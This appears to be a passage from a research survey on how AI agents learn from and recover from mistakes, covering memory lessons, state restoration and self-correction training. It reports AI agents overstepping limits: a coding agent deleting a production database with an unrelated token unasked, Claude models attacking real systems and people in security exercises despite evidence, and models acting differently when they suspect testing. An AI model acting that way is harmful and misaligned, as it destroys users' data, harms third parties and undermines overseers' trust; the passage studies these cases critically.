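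*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from its own experiments. An agent had to find repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". An early version of the paper's memory system had access to that answer, and it stored the advice to reply "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The advice is true but omits the difficult part, checking the repositories. The agent retrieved it for three related tasks and answered "N/A", although the correct answers named repositories. All 24 attempts failed.

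A later version ignored lucky successes and withheld the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons. Its lesson explained how to sort the user's projects by stars and verify the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

Lucky successes are a problem even when an official test does the scoring. WebArena's scorer accepted 7,937 attempts in Song and colleagues' records, but a judge model flagged 412 of them as right for the wrong reasons. In 345 of those, the agent had given no final answer. Two people reviewed a sample of the flags and confirmed 91.5% of those they could clearly judge. A scorer that wrongly accepts one attempt in 20 may be good enough for comparing models, but an agent that learns from those scores can repeat the same unsupported answer on many later tasks.

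*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested more directly whether a stored error causes new ones, using retail tasks for which the agent's memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. Removing the lesson cut the rate of the corresponding error from 50% to 30% and raised task success from 40% to 55%, with 60 runs in each condition. The agent still sometimes made the same mistake without the lesson, so memory was only part of the cause. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it.

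### Errors that return after deletion

In the shop example, deleting the first lesson would stop the agent from reusing it. But the records of the 20 spreadsheet orders would remain, and a model that summarised them could write the second lesson without access to the first. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and distinguishes it from ordinary reuse, in which the agent retrieves the original faulty lesson and follows it.

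In an October 2026 experiment, researchers compared several kinds of memory using Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, online shopping in WebShop and elementary science experiments in ScienceWorld. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

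One design, called Anti-Persistence, stores only records of attempts and their outcomes. Before a task, the model can write a lesson from similar attempts, but the harness discards it when the task ends. The table shows average success across the nine combinations of model and benchmark after the last round.

| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Lessons | 49.0 |
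| Records and lessons | 49.3 |
| Records | 53.5 |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9 |

Agents that kept both records and lessons did worse on average than agents that kept only records. But agents that kept only lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations, so the lessons were useful overall on these tasks, despite any errors in them.

Wang and colleagues also changed Anti-Persistence so that it stored its temporary lessons for later tasks. The success rate fell in all four combinations they tested, by 28.0 and 12.3 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence that keeping the lessons hurt that system's performance, but it doesn't show that error reproduction was the cause. A lesson written for the current task may fit it better than one written for an earlier task.

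The evidence that harmful lessons reproduce is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if success was at least five points lower in runs that retrieved it than in runs that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the original lessons and their descendants look harmful. They therefore describe the pattern as an association, not a causal effect.

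A smaller test with planted errors found little immediate harm. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks with no stored procedures, 40% with useful ones and 20% with versions containing a wrong rule. With the wrong rules, it completed about one fewer task than with no memory.

### Trying to disprove a lesson before storing it

One reason a lesson can look good and still do harm is that the agent judges it by the task that produced it. In a November 2026 diagnostic study, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, tested lessons on four groups of tasks: the original task, similar tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that look similar but call for something else, and tasks that the agent could already solve. They measured the average effect of a lesson $u$ on a group $C$ as

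$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left[J(\Theta \oplus u, x) - J(\Theta, x)\right],$$

where $J$ is the score on task $x$, $\Theta$ is the agent and $\Theta \oplus u$ is the same agent with the lesson added.

Many lessons helped the agent on similar tasks but hurt its performance on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on these lookalikes and on tasks the agent could already solve. Errors built up as the agent added lessons, especially if it chose them only because they improved its performance on the original task. However, some harmful lessons contained a valid rule with too wide a scope, and narrowing the scope preserved much of the benefit.

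As a remedy, the researchers treat each lesson as a hypothesis and try to falsify it before storing it. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check. The harness then adds the lesson temporarily and by default runs 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to expose overgeneralisation and 16 that the agent could already solve. The harness stores the lesson only if it helps enough and does little harm. If the failures fall within a clear subset of cases, the agent gets one chance to narrow the lesson.

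In the shop example, a good test would be an order for an item that sold out this morning. "Use the stock spreadsheet" would fail it, while "If the inventory tool times out, try again before using the spreadsheet" would probably pass.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on similar tasks, because they failed 22.8% of the falsification tests on average, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. Some of that gap is guaranteed, since the system used these same results to choose which lessons to store. Removing the falsification tests gives a better measure of their value. Without them, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, but success on WebArena fell only from 39.8% to 37.4%.

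Passing 16 tests doesn't prove that a lesson is safe. A lesson that fails in 10% of lookalike cases would still pass 16 independent tests about 18.5% of the time ($0.9^{16} \approx 0.185$). The method also requires a lot of testing. The agent can propose three lessons after each task, which means up to 120 test cases, each scored with and without the lesson. It also needs a program that can check the results, and a setting where a failed test does no damage. When a language model decided which lessons to store, WebArena success was 36.7%, slightly lower than with no falsification tests.

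### How much does memory help?

*ReasoningBank* (2025) introduced a popular memory system that records general strategies drawn from both successes and failures, and reported consistent gains. Song and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tested it with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. It raised all eight average scores on WebArena and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. On WebArena, giving an agent without memory 50 steps instead of 30 helped every model more than adding ReasoningBank did. Song and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, so they may have had less reason to tune it carefully.

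Their own system, Hippo, raised the same eight averages by 7.0 to 8.7 points. It has the agent attempt each task eight times and compares the attempts, which helps separate a bad strategy from a good one carried out badly. It also checks each new lesson against related ones already in memory, discards duplicates, and replaces conflicting advice with lessons that specify when they apply.

Some of Hippo's gain on WebArena may come from learning the scorer's conventions. In one task, an agent had to find how much a user had spent on food. All eight attempts failed, and the judge, which was given the correct answer, wrote that the total should include a share of the shipping charge. Hippo stored this as a lesson. On a later question about home decoration, the agent answered $265.69 and succeeded in all eight attempts, whereas without memory it answered $260.69 and failed every time. The $5 difference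 was shipping, which many people would leave out. On the programming problems, however, the judge was given neither the correct solutions nor the test results, and Hippo's gains were about as large, so leaked answers can't explain the whole improvement.

Song and colleagues also compared ways of writing and updating lessons, using GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena.

| Memory | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
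| None | 64.2 |
| A separate summary of each attempt, all kept | 61.3 |
| Lessons from comparing attempts, all kept | 70.1 |
| Lessons from comparing attempts, freely rewritten | 54.6 |
| Lessons from comparing attempts, replaced when they conflict (Hippo) | 72.9 |

Most of the improvement came from comparing attempts before writing a lesson. Consolidation added less than three points here, and when the model could freely rewrite its old lessons, the agent scored well below one with no memory.

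Consolidation mattered more over a long series of tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 450 programming tasks in sequence, ReasoningBank and another system that stores routines improved its results at first. Both eventually did worse than the agent with no memory, even on tasks from the start of the sequence. After 400 tasks, Hippo completed 86% of the first 50 tasks and 82% of 50 unseen ones, while a version of Hippo that kept every lesson completed 72% and 66%. These gaps amount to only seven and eight tasks, and the experiment used only one task order. Still, Hippo did better with 83 stored lessons than ReasoningBank did with 665.

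New entries can crowd out useful old ones because the harness retrieves only a few at a time, so wrong lessons may not be the main reason for the decline. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that protecting memories with a good record reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. This effect is much smaller than the decline in Song and colleagues' experiment, but it shows that an agent can get worse at old tasks even if everything it stores is true.

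Lessons can also stop an agent from repeating a mistake, though not reliably. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 earlier mistakes on three benchmarks. With lessons from its own repairs, the agent solved 18.9% of these cases all three times it encountered them again, compared with 9.7% without the lessons.

### Do agents follow their lessons?

A stored lesson matters only if the agent acts on it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do so by tampering with the memories of four existing systems. The researchers shuffled or replaced the records of past attempts. They also corrupted the stored lessons, swapped them for irrelevant ones or replaced them with meaningless symbols.

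Tampering with the records usually hurt performance, but tampering with the lessons often made little difference. Larger models showed the same pattern, and follow-up tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave similar results. In ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four WebArena sites tested, but replacing their text with symbols such as "%$#&" barely lowered it. Some of the benefit seems to have come from having any text in that position.

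Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents may not follow lessons from past experience: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved advice, and the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks. Another possibility is that agents do follow the lessons, but the helpful and harmful ones cancel out in the average result.

Agents clearly follow some of what they store. The "N/A" advice changed the agent's answers on three tasks. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), erasing every mention of one technique from an agent's notes changed what the agent could do. After 30 hours in a simulated world, some agents in that study did worse than agents with no experience of it. The researchers suspect that false beliefs in the agents' notes were the reason.

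Specific lessons are probably both the most useful and the most dangerous, because an instruction to skip the inventory tool changes the agent's next action, while a reminder to "verify the result" is easy to ignore.

Agents that keep records instead of lessons have the same problem, because they copy the records closely. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models use a tool again after the meaning of its values had silently changed, for instance so that priority 4 was now the highest instead of priority 1. When the documentation didn't explain the values, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, every time with experience that was still valid, and only 23% of the time with outdated experience, although the outdated records accurately described a call that had once worked.

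## Can an agent undo a mistake, and when does the repair do the damage?

When an agent saves over the wrong file, the old contents are gone, and better reasoning afterward won't bring them back. The agent has to continue from the changed state, start the task again, or restore the software to its state before the mistake. A poor choice can make matters worse, and agents have caused some of their most serious losses while trying to fix something small.

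### Working onward, restarting and restoring

Working onward means accepting the current state and finding a route from there to the goal. It is usually the quickest option, and it is enough when the mistake has no important lasting effects. But if an agent tidying a folder of reports saves this year's summary over last year's, it can finish tidying and pass a test that only checks for the new summary, even though the user has lost the old one.

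Restarting removes the damage only if somebody can reset the software. Researchers routinely reset their test computers, but a bank won't reset its servers to undo an agent's mistake. If the agent repeats the task without a reset, it may pay the same bill twice. Restarting also throws away whatever the agent had done correctly.

Restoration returns the software to an earlier, intact state, from which the agent continues. An undo command or a browser's back button sometimes does this in one step, but many desktop programs have no equivalent. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Recovery* that web tasks, where a harness can often go back automatically, make up only 13% of OSWorld and 21% of WindowsAgentArena, two common tests of desktop agents. In other tasks, the agent has to work out how to restore the earlier state using the mouse and keyboard.

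An agent can't undo some actions. It can't unsend an email, although it can send a correction. A refund returns the money from a duplicate payment, but the payment and the refund both stay in the accounts.

To estimate how much perfect restoration would help, Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld runs that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed. Another model marked where each run first went wrong. The researchers restored the computer to a chosen earlier point by resetting it and replaying the agent's actions up to that point, then gave the agent five new attempts. Continuing from just before the error worked better than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. Continuing from a random step before the error also worked better than restarting, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping correct work and that the exact step matters less.

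### The same screen with a different state behind it

An agent judges whether it has restored the software mainly by what it can see. But if it changes a setting and closes the settings window, the screen may look the same as before, even though the changed setting is still in a configuration file. The change may not matter until the agent exports a document an hour later.

Comparing screenshots would miss this. The researchers therefore count two states as equivalent only if the same actions lead to the same results from both. Let $s_k$ be the state the agent should return to, $\hat{s}$ the state it actually reaches, and $a_k, \ldots, a_T$ the actions that originally completed the task from $s_k$. If $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state after an action and $\Phi$ is the task's official test, the restoration passes when

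$$\Phi\big(\mathcal{T}(\cdots\mathcal{T}(\hat{s}, a_k)\cdots, a_T)\big) = 1$$

and the screenshot of $\hat{s}$ also matches the original almost exactly.

The replay reveals hidden damage only if the damage affects the rest of the task. In the folder example, the original actions would still produce a tidy folder with the new summary, even though last year's summary could still be missing. A pass therefore means that the agent can finish this task from the restored state, but it doesn't guarantee that everything was restored.

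### Testing whether agents can go back

Bang and colleagues built this check into a test called ReTRACE, published in October 2026. It works in four steps.

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if all three replays succeed, so that a later failure is unlikely to be the software's fault.
2. They replay the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target. The same model then receives an instruction to take the task off course, usually with one wrong action and in a harder version with up to five.
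3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to act from the damaged state.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original actions and run the official test.

In one condition, the agent continued with its task. In the other, the harness prompted it to restore the earlier state and gave it a screenshot of that state. The table shows how often agents on OSWorld restored the state without being prompted, averaged over three trials.

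| Model | Up to 2 steps (%) | Up to 4 steps (%) | Up to 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The better agents may have done worse with more steps because of how the test is scored. An agent that closes an unwanted window in two steps and then continues the task has moved past the target state by step ten, so it scores zero even though it dealt with the mistake. This is a simpler explanation than Bang and colleagues' reading, which is that extra steps don't help agents restore a state. The low scores show that agents seldom stop at an earlier state when nobody has asked them to, but they aren't evidence that agents fail to deal with their mistakes.

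Explicit instructions raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B improved most, so they were able to restore a state more often than they normally did. Even these models often failed, although the harness told them that they needed to go back and exactly where to go. In ordinary use, an agent would have to work out for itself when to go back and where.

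UI-TARS and EvoCUA, which were trained specifically to operate computers, gained less. In several OSWorld trials with different settings, EvoCUA restored the state after one wrong action at most 4.4% of the time, even with instructions. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move towards a goal may weaken the ability to go back. Training on expert recordings could plausibly have this effect, just as a model trained on good driving rarely learns to steer back from the edge of the road. But two specialised models are not much evidence, and EvoCUA restored 14% to 20% of states on Windows.

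The test also leaves out some of the hardest cases. For the one-action version, the researchers removed examples in which the damaged screen looked very similar to the target. This makes sense for a test of deliberate restoration, but it excludes most mistakes that leave no visible trace, which an agent is least likely to notice.

### Does restoration help agents finish tasks?

Bang and colleagues then added restoration to full OSWorld tasks. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked every step for errors and chose the point to return to. The agent had up to ten extra steps to get there. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed over two runs, with the spread between runs.

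| Model | Without restoration | With restoration | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 ± 0.6 | 41.6 ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 ± 1.6 | 15.7 ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 ± 4.4 | 51.6 ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

The two gains and the two falls could all be noise. With only two runs per condition, a change would have to be much larger to stand out from a model's ordinary variation, so the table doesn't establish that restoration helps strong models or harms weak ones.

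A separate experiment tested four versions of restoration on Qwen3.5-9B, with three runs of each. The versions differed in how much of its history the agent saw while restoring. Without restoration, the agent completed 39.4% of tasks, with a spread of 1.2 points. Three of the versions raised this by 0.8 to 1.7 points, again within the noise. The fourth reached 44.3%, with a spread of 1.9 points. That 4.9-point gain is probably real, although picking the best of four versions tends to exaggerate it. In this version, the agent saw its history up to the target state but not the mistaken steps that followed. Hiding those steps may have kept the agent from repeating them, as the work on self-conditioning would predict.

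A failed restoration can probably do harm, whatever the scores show. After each attempt to restore the state, the harness cut the agent's history back to the chosen step and told the agent that the environment had recovered. If the restoration had failed, this message was false, and the agent no longer had a record of what had gone wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents made more mistakes under similar conditions, when the history looked clean but the software still held the error.

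Bang and colleagues give two examples. One agent had to change a document's font and returned to what should have been an open font menu. A terminal window was covering the menu, but the agent scrolled as though it could see the list of fonts. Another agent had to align text on a slide. After the restoration, the cursor happened to be on the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. EvoCUA also did worse as the harness allowed it more restoration attempts, as one would expect if most attempts left the software in a new wrong state.

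### The PocketOS deletion

In these experiments, a bad repair made an agent fail one test task, but PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses, temporarily lost its customers' data. The following account of the loss, which happened on 24 April 2026, comes from a post its founder published the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

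1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nobody had asked it to.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.
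4. The agent apparently guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live production data. The backups stored with it disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message in which Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data.

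Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a powerful token and used it to delete a production volume, but their accounts differ on some details. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that all of Railway's tokens carried full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. Both sides had an interest in how readers divided the blame.

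A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had already run into this difference over a volume deleted on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the website. An agent that had read about the window could have wrongly assumed that it applied to its own command. Railway has since extended the window to the programming interface.

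### How sure does an agent need to be?

A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that a deletion will hit live data, the loss would cost $L$ hours of work, and a reliable check takes $c$ hours. Skipping the check makes sense only if

$$q < \frac{c}{L}.$$

If the check takes one minute and a wrong deletion would lose 80 hours of work, $c/L$ is about 0.0002, so the agent would have to be more than 99.98% sure that the volume was disposable to skip the check. If it could undo the deletion with half an hour's work, 97% would be enough, assuming somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone.

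An agent that treats a deletion like any other step will therefore check far too little. Most actions in a trajectory are cheap to reverse, so acting first and correcting later usually works well. Duan and colleagues found that agents resolved more than half of their desktop errors, typically within a couple of steps. The same habit is dangerous when one command can remove the data that a correction would need. ("What makes self-correction more reliable?" covers snapshots and approval steps, which reduce the cost of a wrong guess or give a person the chance to catch it.)

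### Why the confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken its own rules against destructive actions. Many readers took this as an explanation. Live Science used a line from it as a headline, *I violated every principle I was given*.

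The agent wrote this confession after the loss, in response to a question that made clear something had gone wrong. A language model can write a convincing account from the question, the command and the rules in its instructions. Most of the confession restates these, and it would probably read much the same whatever had led to the command. The agent may have guessed wrongly about staging. It may equally never have considered which environment the volume belonged to, and added the guess afterwards because it would explain the result.

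Clearer labels on production volumes might help prevent the next case if the agent guessed wrong, but if it never considered the question, it might ignore the labels too. Its reasoning just before the command would be better evidence of which happened, though a model's written reasoning isn't always complete. Rerunning the agent many times from the same point in a copy of the environment, with and without a label marking the volume as live, would be better still.

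Anthropic made a similar mistake with its own models. In July 2026, it reported that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after running such experiments, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. When questioned later, one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

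### A clean-up with an outdated list

Another loss began during a clean-up, when the agent had the wrong information about what was live. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online data engineering courses. According to Tom's Hardware, Grigorev was moving a second website onto the same cloud infrastructure, although Claude had advised against combining the two. The move used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file".

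During the move, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set out to remove some newly created resources. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent had unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one. It then ran the command to destroy everything Terraform managed. Grigorev saw the command and let it run because he thought Terraform should remove what it had created. The command deleted the live database, the network and the servers behind the course platform. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, it also deleted the automatic snapshots. Grigorev later recovered from the loss and described how in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

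The stale state here was literally an out-of-date file. The command did what it was supposed to do with that file, and its success message would have been accurate. The logic behind the clean-up would also have been reasonable if the list had been current. The list needed to be compared with the running infrastructure before the command ran, because a later check could only confirm the loss.

Grigorev was watching, but it didn't help because he and the agent relied on the same false assumption. Approving a command by name is a weak safeguard if the name doesn't show what the command will delete.

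### When agents discount signs that a system is real

In both cases, a false belief about which system was live seems a natural explanation. Researchers have tested this explanation more closely in separate security exercises where AI models attacked systems. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into real systems.

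The models made different mistakes. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the task history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was clear enough, but the model interpreted it differently while trying to finish the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one.

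Opus 4.7 mistakenly believed that the attack was authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic found that making the environment look more real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

A UK government team found an even weaker link between evidence and behaviour in another incident. In July 2026, Mythos 5 targeted real people who had nothing to do with a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation for the UK AI Security Institute with simulated software, so nobody could be harmed. Before the model resumed, they edited the summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real, unrelated person.

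With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked just as often. Even with 16 such edits, it continued in every run. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain what it did, since its behaviour didn't change even when its answers suggested it no longer held that belief.

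An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary ruling out the attack, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still too many, but it suggests that telling an agent plainly what it may not do can work when giving it facts about the target doesn't. The agent may still disobey, and Crane's agent apparently already had a rule against destructive commands.

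Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, nothing in the reasoning shows that the agent considered such harm, so it makes little sense to ask what the agent concluded about it.

These results come from tests that asked models to attack something, with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would delete live data. The replays were also simulated, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but the researchers think this was partly because it suspected its behaviour was being tested. In Anthropic's replication of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action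 about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

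## What makes self-correction more reliable?

Some remedies train the model to correct itself better. Others leave the model as it is and change the system around it to provide help when an error is likely to persist, make mistakes easier to undo, or require approval before risky actions.

### Why imitating corrections isn't enough

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems. Afterward, reviewing its answers raised the model's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. When they added examples in which a right answer stays right, the review did not change any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

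Distribution shift was part of the problem. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes a model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting the old answers and worse at correcting its new ones. It also learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which scores just as well on the training problems. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also led to it.

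Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift away from the original model's, so it can improve only through the review. In the second stage both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus of

$$k\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $k = 2$, fixing a wrong answer earns 2 extra points, spoiling a right one costs 2, and leaving an answer alone earns nothing extra. In principle, a model could exploit this bonus by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened, since first answers improved from 52.6% to 60.0%.

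After training, a review raised the model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Most of the change came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. The share it spoiled fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The accuracy above which a review does more harm than good therefore rose from about 24% to 86%.

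A coding test shows why a model should practise on its own mistakes, as SCoRe did. A version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained by imitation repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%). But when each model reviewed its own programs, SCoRe's accuracy rose by 12.2 points, while the imitation-trained model's fell by 1.8. Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe to correct each answer only once, and the tasks involved no changes outside the text.

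### Checking and repairing the model's own work

Luo and colleagues applied the same principle to agents that work in a terminal. Their method needs a stronger model as a teacher, and they used GLM-5.2.

1. The smaller model works on a task until it has a complete solution, which may be right or wrong.
2. GLM-5.2 takes over in the same terminal, with the same history. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any defects and check again.
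3. The task's official test scores the result, and the researchers keep only the runs that pass.
4. They remove the temporary instruction and train the smaller model to reproduce GLM-5.2's part. The smaller model's own work stays in the context, but the training doesn't reward imitating it.

The table compares this with training on GLM-5.2's full transcripts, using the same tasks and number of examples. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems, tests whether the skill carries over to other work. All figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

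| Model and training | TerminalBench2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 26.6 | 62.0 |
| Full transcripts | 27.7 | 36.1 |
| Checking its own solutions | 36.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 46.4 | 70.5 |
| Full transcripts | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Checking its own solutions | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 38.2 | 65.7 |
| Full transcripts | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| Checking its own solutions | 49.8 | 70.0 |

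The gains on TerminalBench2.1 ranged from 9.7 to 16.9 points, but better correction accounts for only part of them. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from the work that followed. The models spoiled correct solutions in under 2% of runs.

Luo and colleagues tested whether it matters whose solution the teacher repairs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of examples that differed only in which model had produced the first solution. The trained model completed 33.3% of tasks when the first solutions were its own and 29.2% when they came from GLM-5.2. First solutions from the two larger Qwen models led to completion rates between these two, and the differences from either rate could be due to chance.

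The best trained model still scored about 15 points below GLM-5.2. The method passes on an ability that a stronger model already has, so it doesn't show how to improve the strongest models.

Reinforcement learning can partly replace the teacher. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 6,000 examples of DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovering from the smaller model's failed attempts. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, without the teacher. Whenever an attempt failed, the system saved the state of the terminal, and the model later made 16 separate attempts to recover from that state. It learned from whether each attempt passed the task's test. Newer failures replaced older ones, so the model kept training on the kinds of mistakes it was currently making.

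On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after the demonstrations and to 34.8% after the practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which always starts tasks from the beginning, reached 28.0%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the advantage of practising recovery over ordinary reinforcement learning is about six tasks. The model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems also rose, from 73.3% to 93.3%, so some of the overall gain probably came from better general reasoning.

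In both stages of ReTerm, the prompt stated that the model's previous attempt had failed. This trains the model to diagnose and repair errors, but in ordinary use an agent also has to discover the failure for itself. Luo and colleagues' training examples contain no such notice and include solutions that were already correct, so a model can also learn from them when not to make changes. Recovery remained difficult even with the notice in training. Xie and colleagues sorted errors into five types, and the trained agent recovered from at most 32% of errors in each type except mistaken use of commands.

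### Whose mistakes, and how many?

The mistakes in the training data for agents that operate a screen also need to resemble the agent's own. Bu and colleagues found that existing training sets contain mostly mistakes that are immediately visible, such as a misplaced click, while agents often fail because of bad plans that cause visible problems several steps later.

The researchers collected agents' mistakes by having three models attempt 20,000 tasks. The system returned to steps where the models were likely to go wrong and let them continue. When a run failed, it went back to the suspected error and tried a recovery, using advice drawn from other attempts at the same task. To test whether the source of the mistakes mattered, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four mixtures of 100,000 examples each.

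| Training examples | Tasks completed after an error (%) | OSWorld tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People's work, no corrections | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| People's work, 10% corrections of people's errors | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| People's work, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Agents' work, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Replacing people's errors with agents' errors in a tenth of the training examples raised success after an error by 8 points. But when corrections made up 30% of the examples, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. Bu and colleagues also saw trained agents waste steps reconsidering work that was correct.

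Even after training, correction succeeded less often when it started late. The larger of the two final models completed 49.7% of tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake and 33.2% when it took over five steps later.

### Does the training cover new failures?

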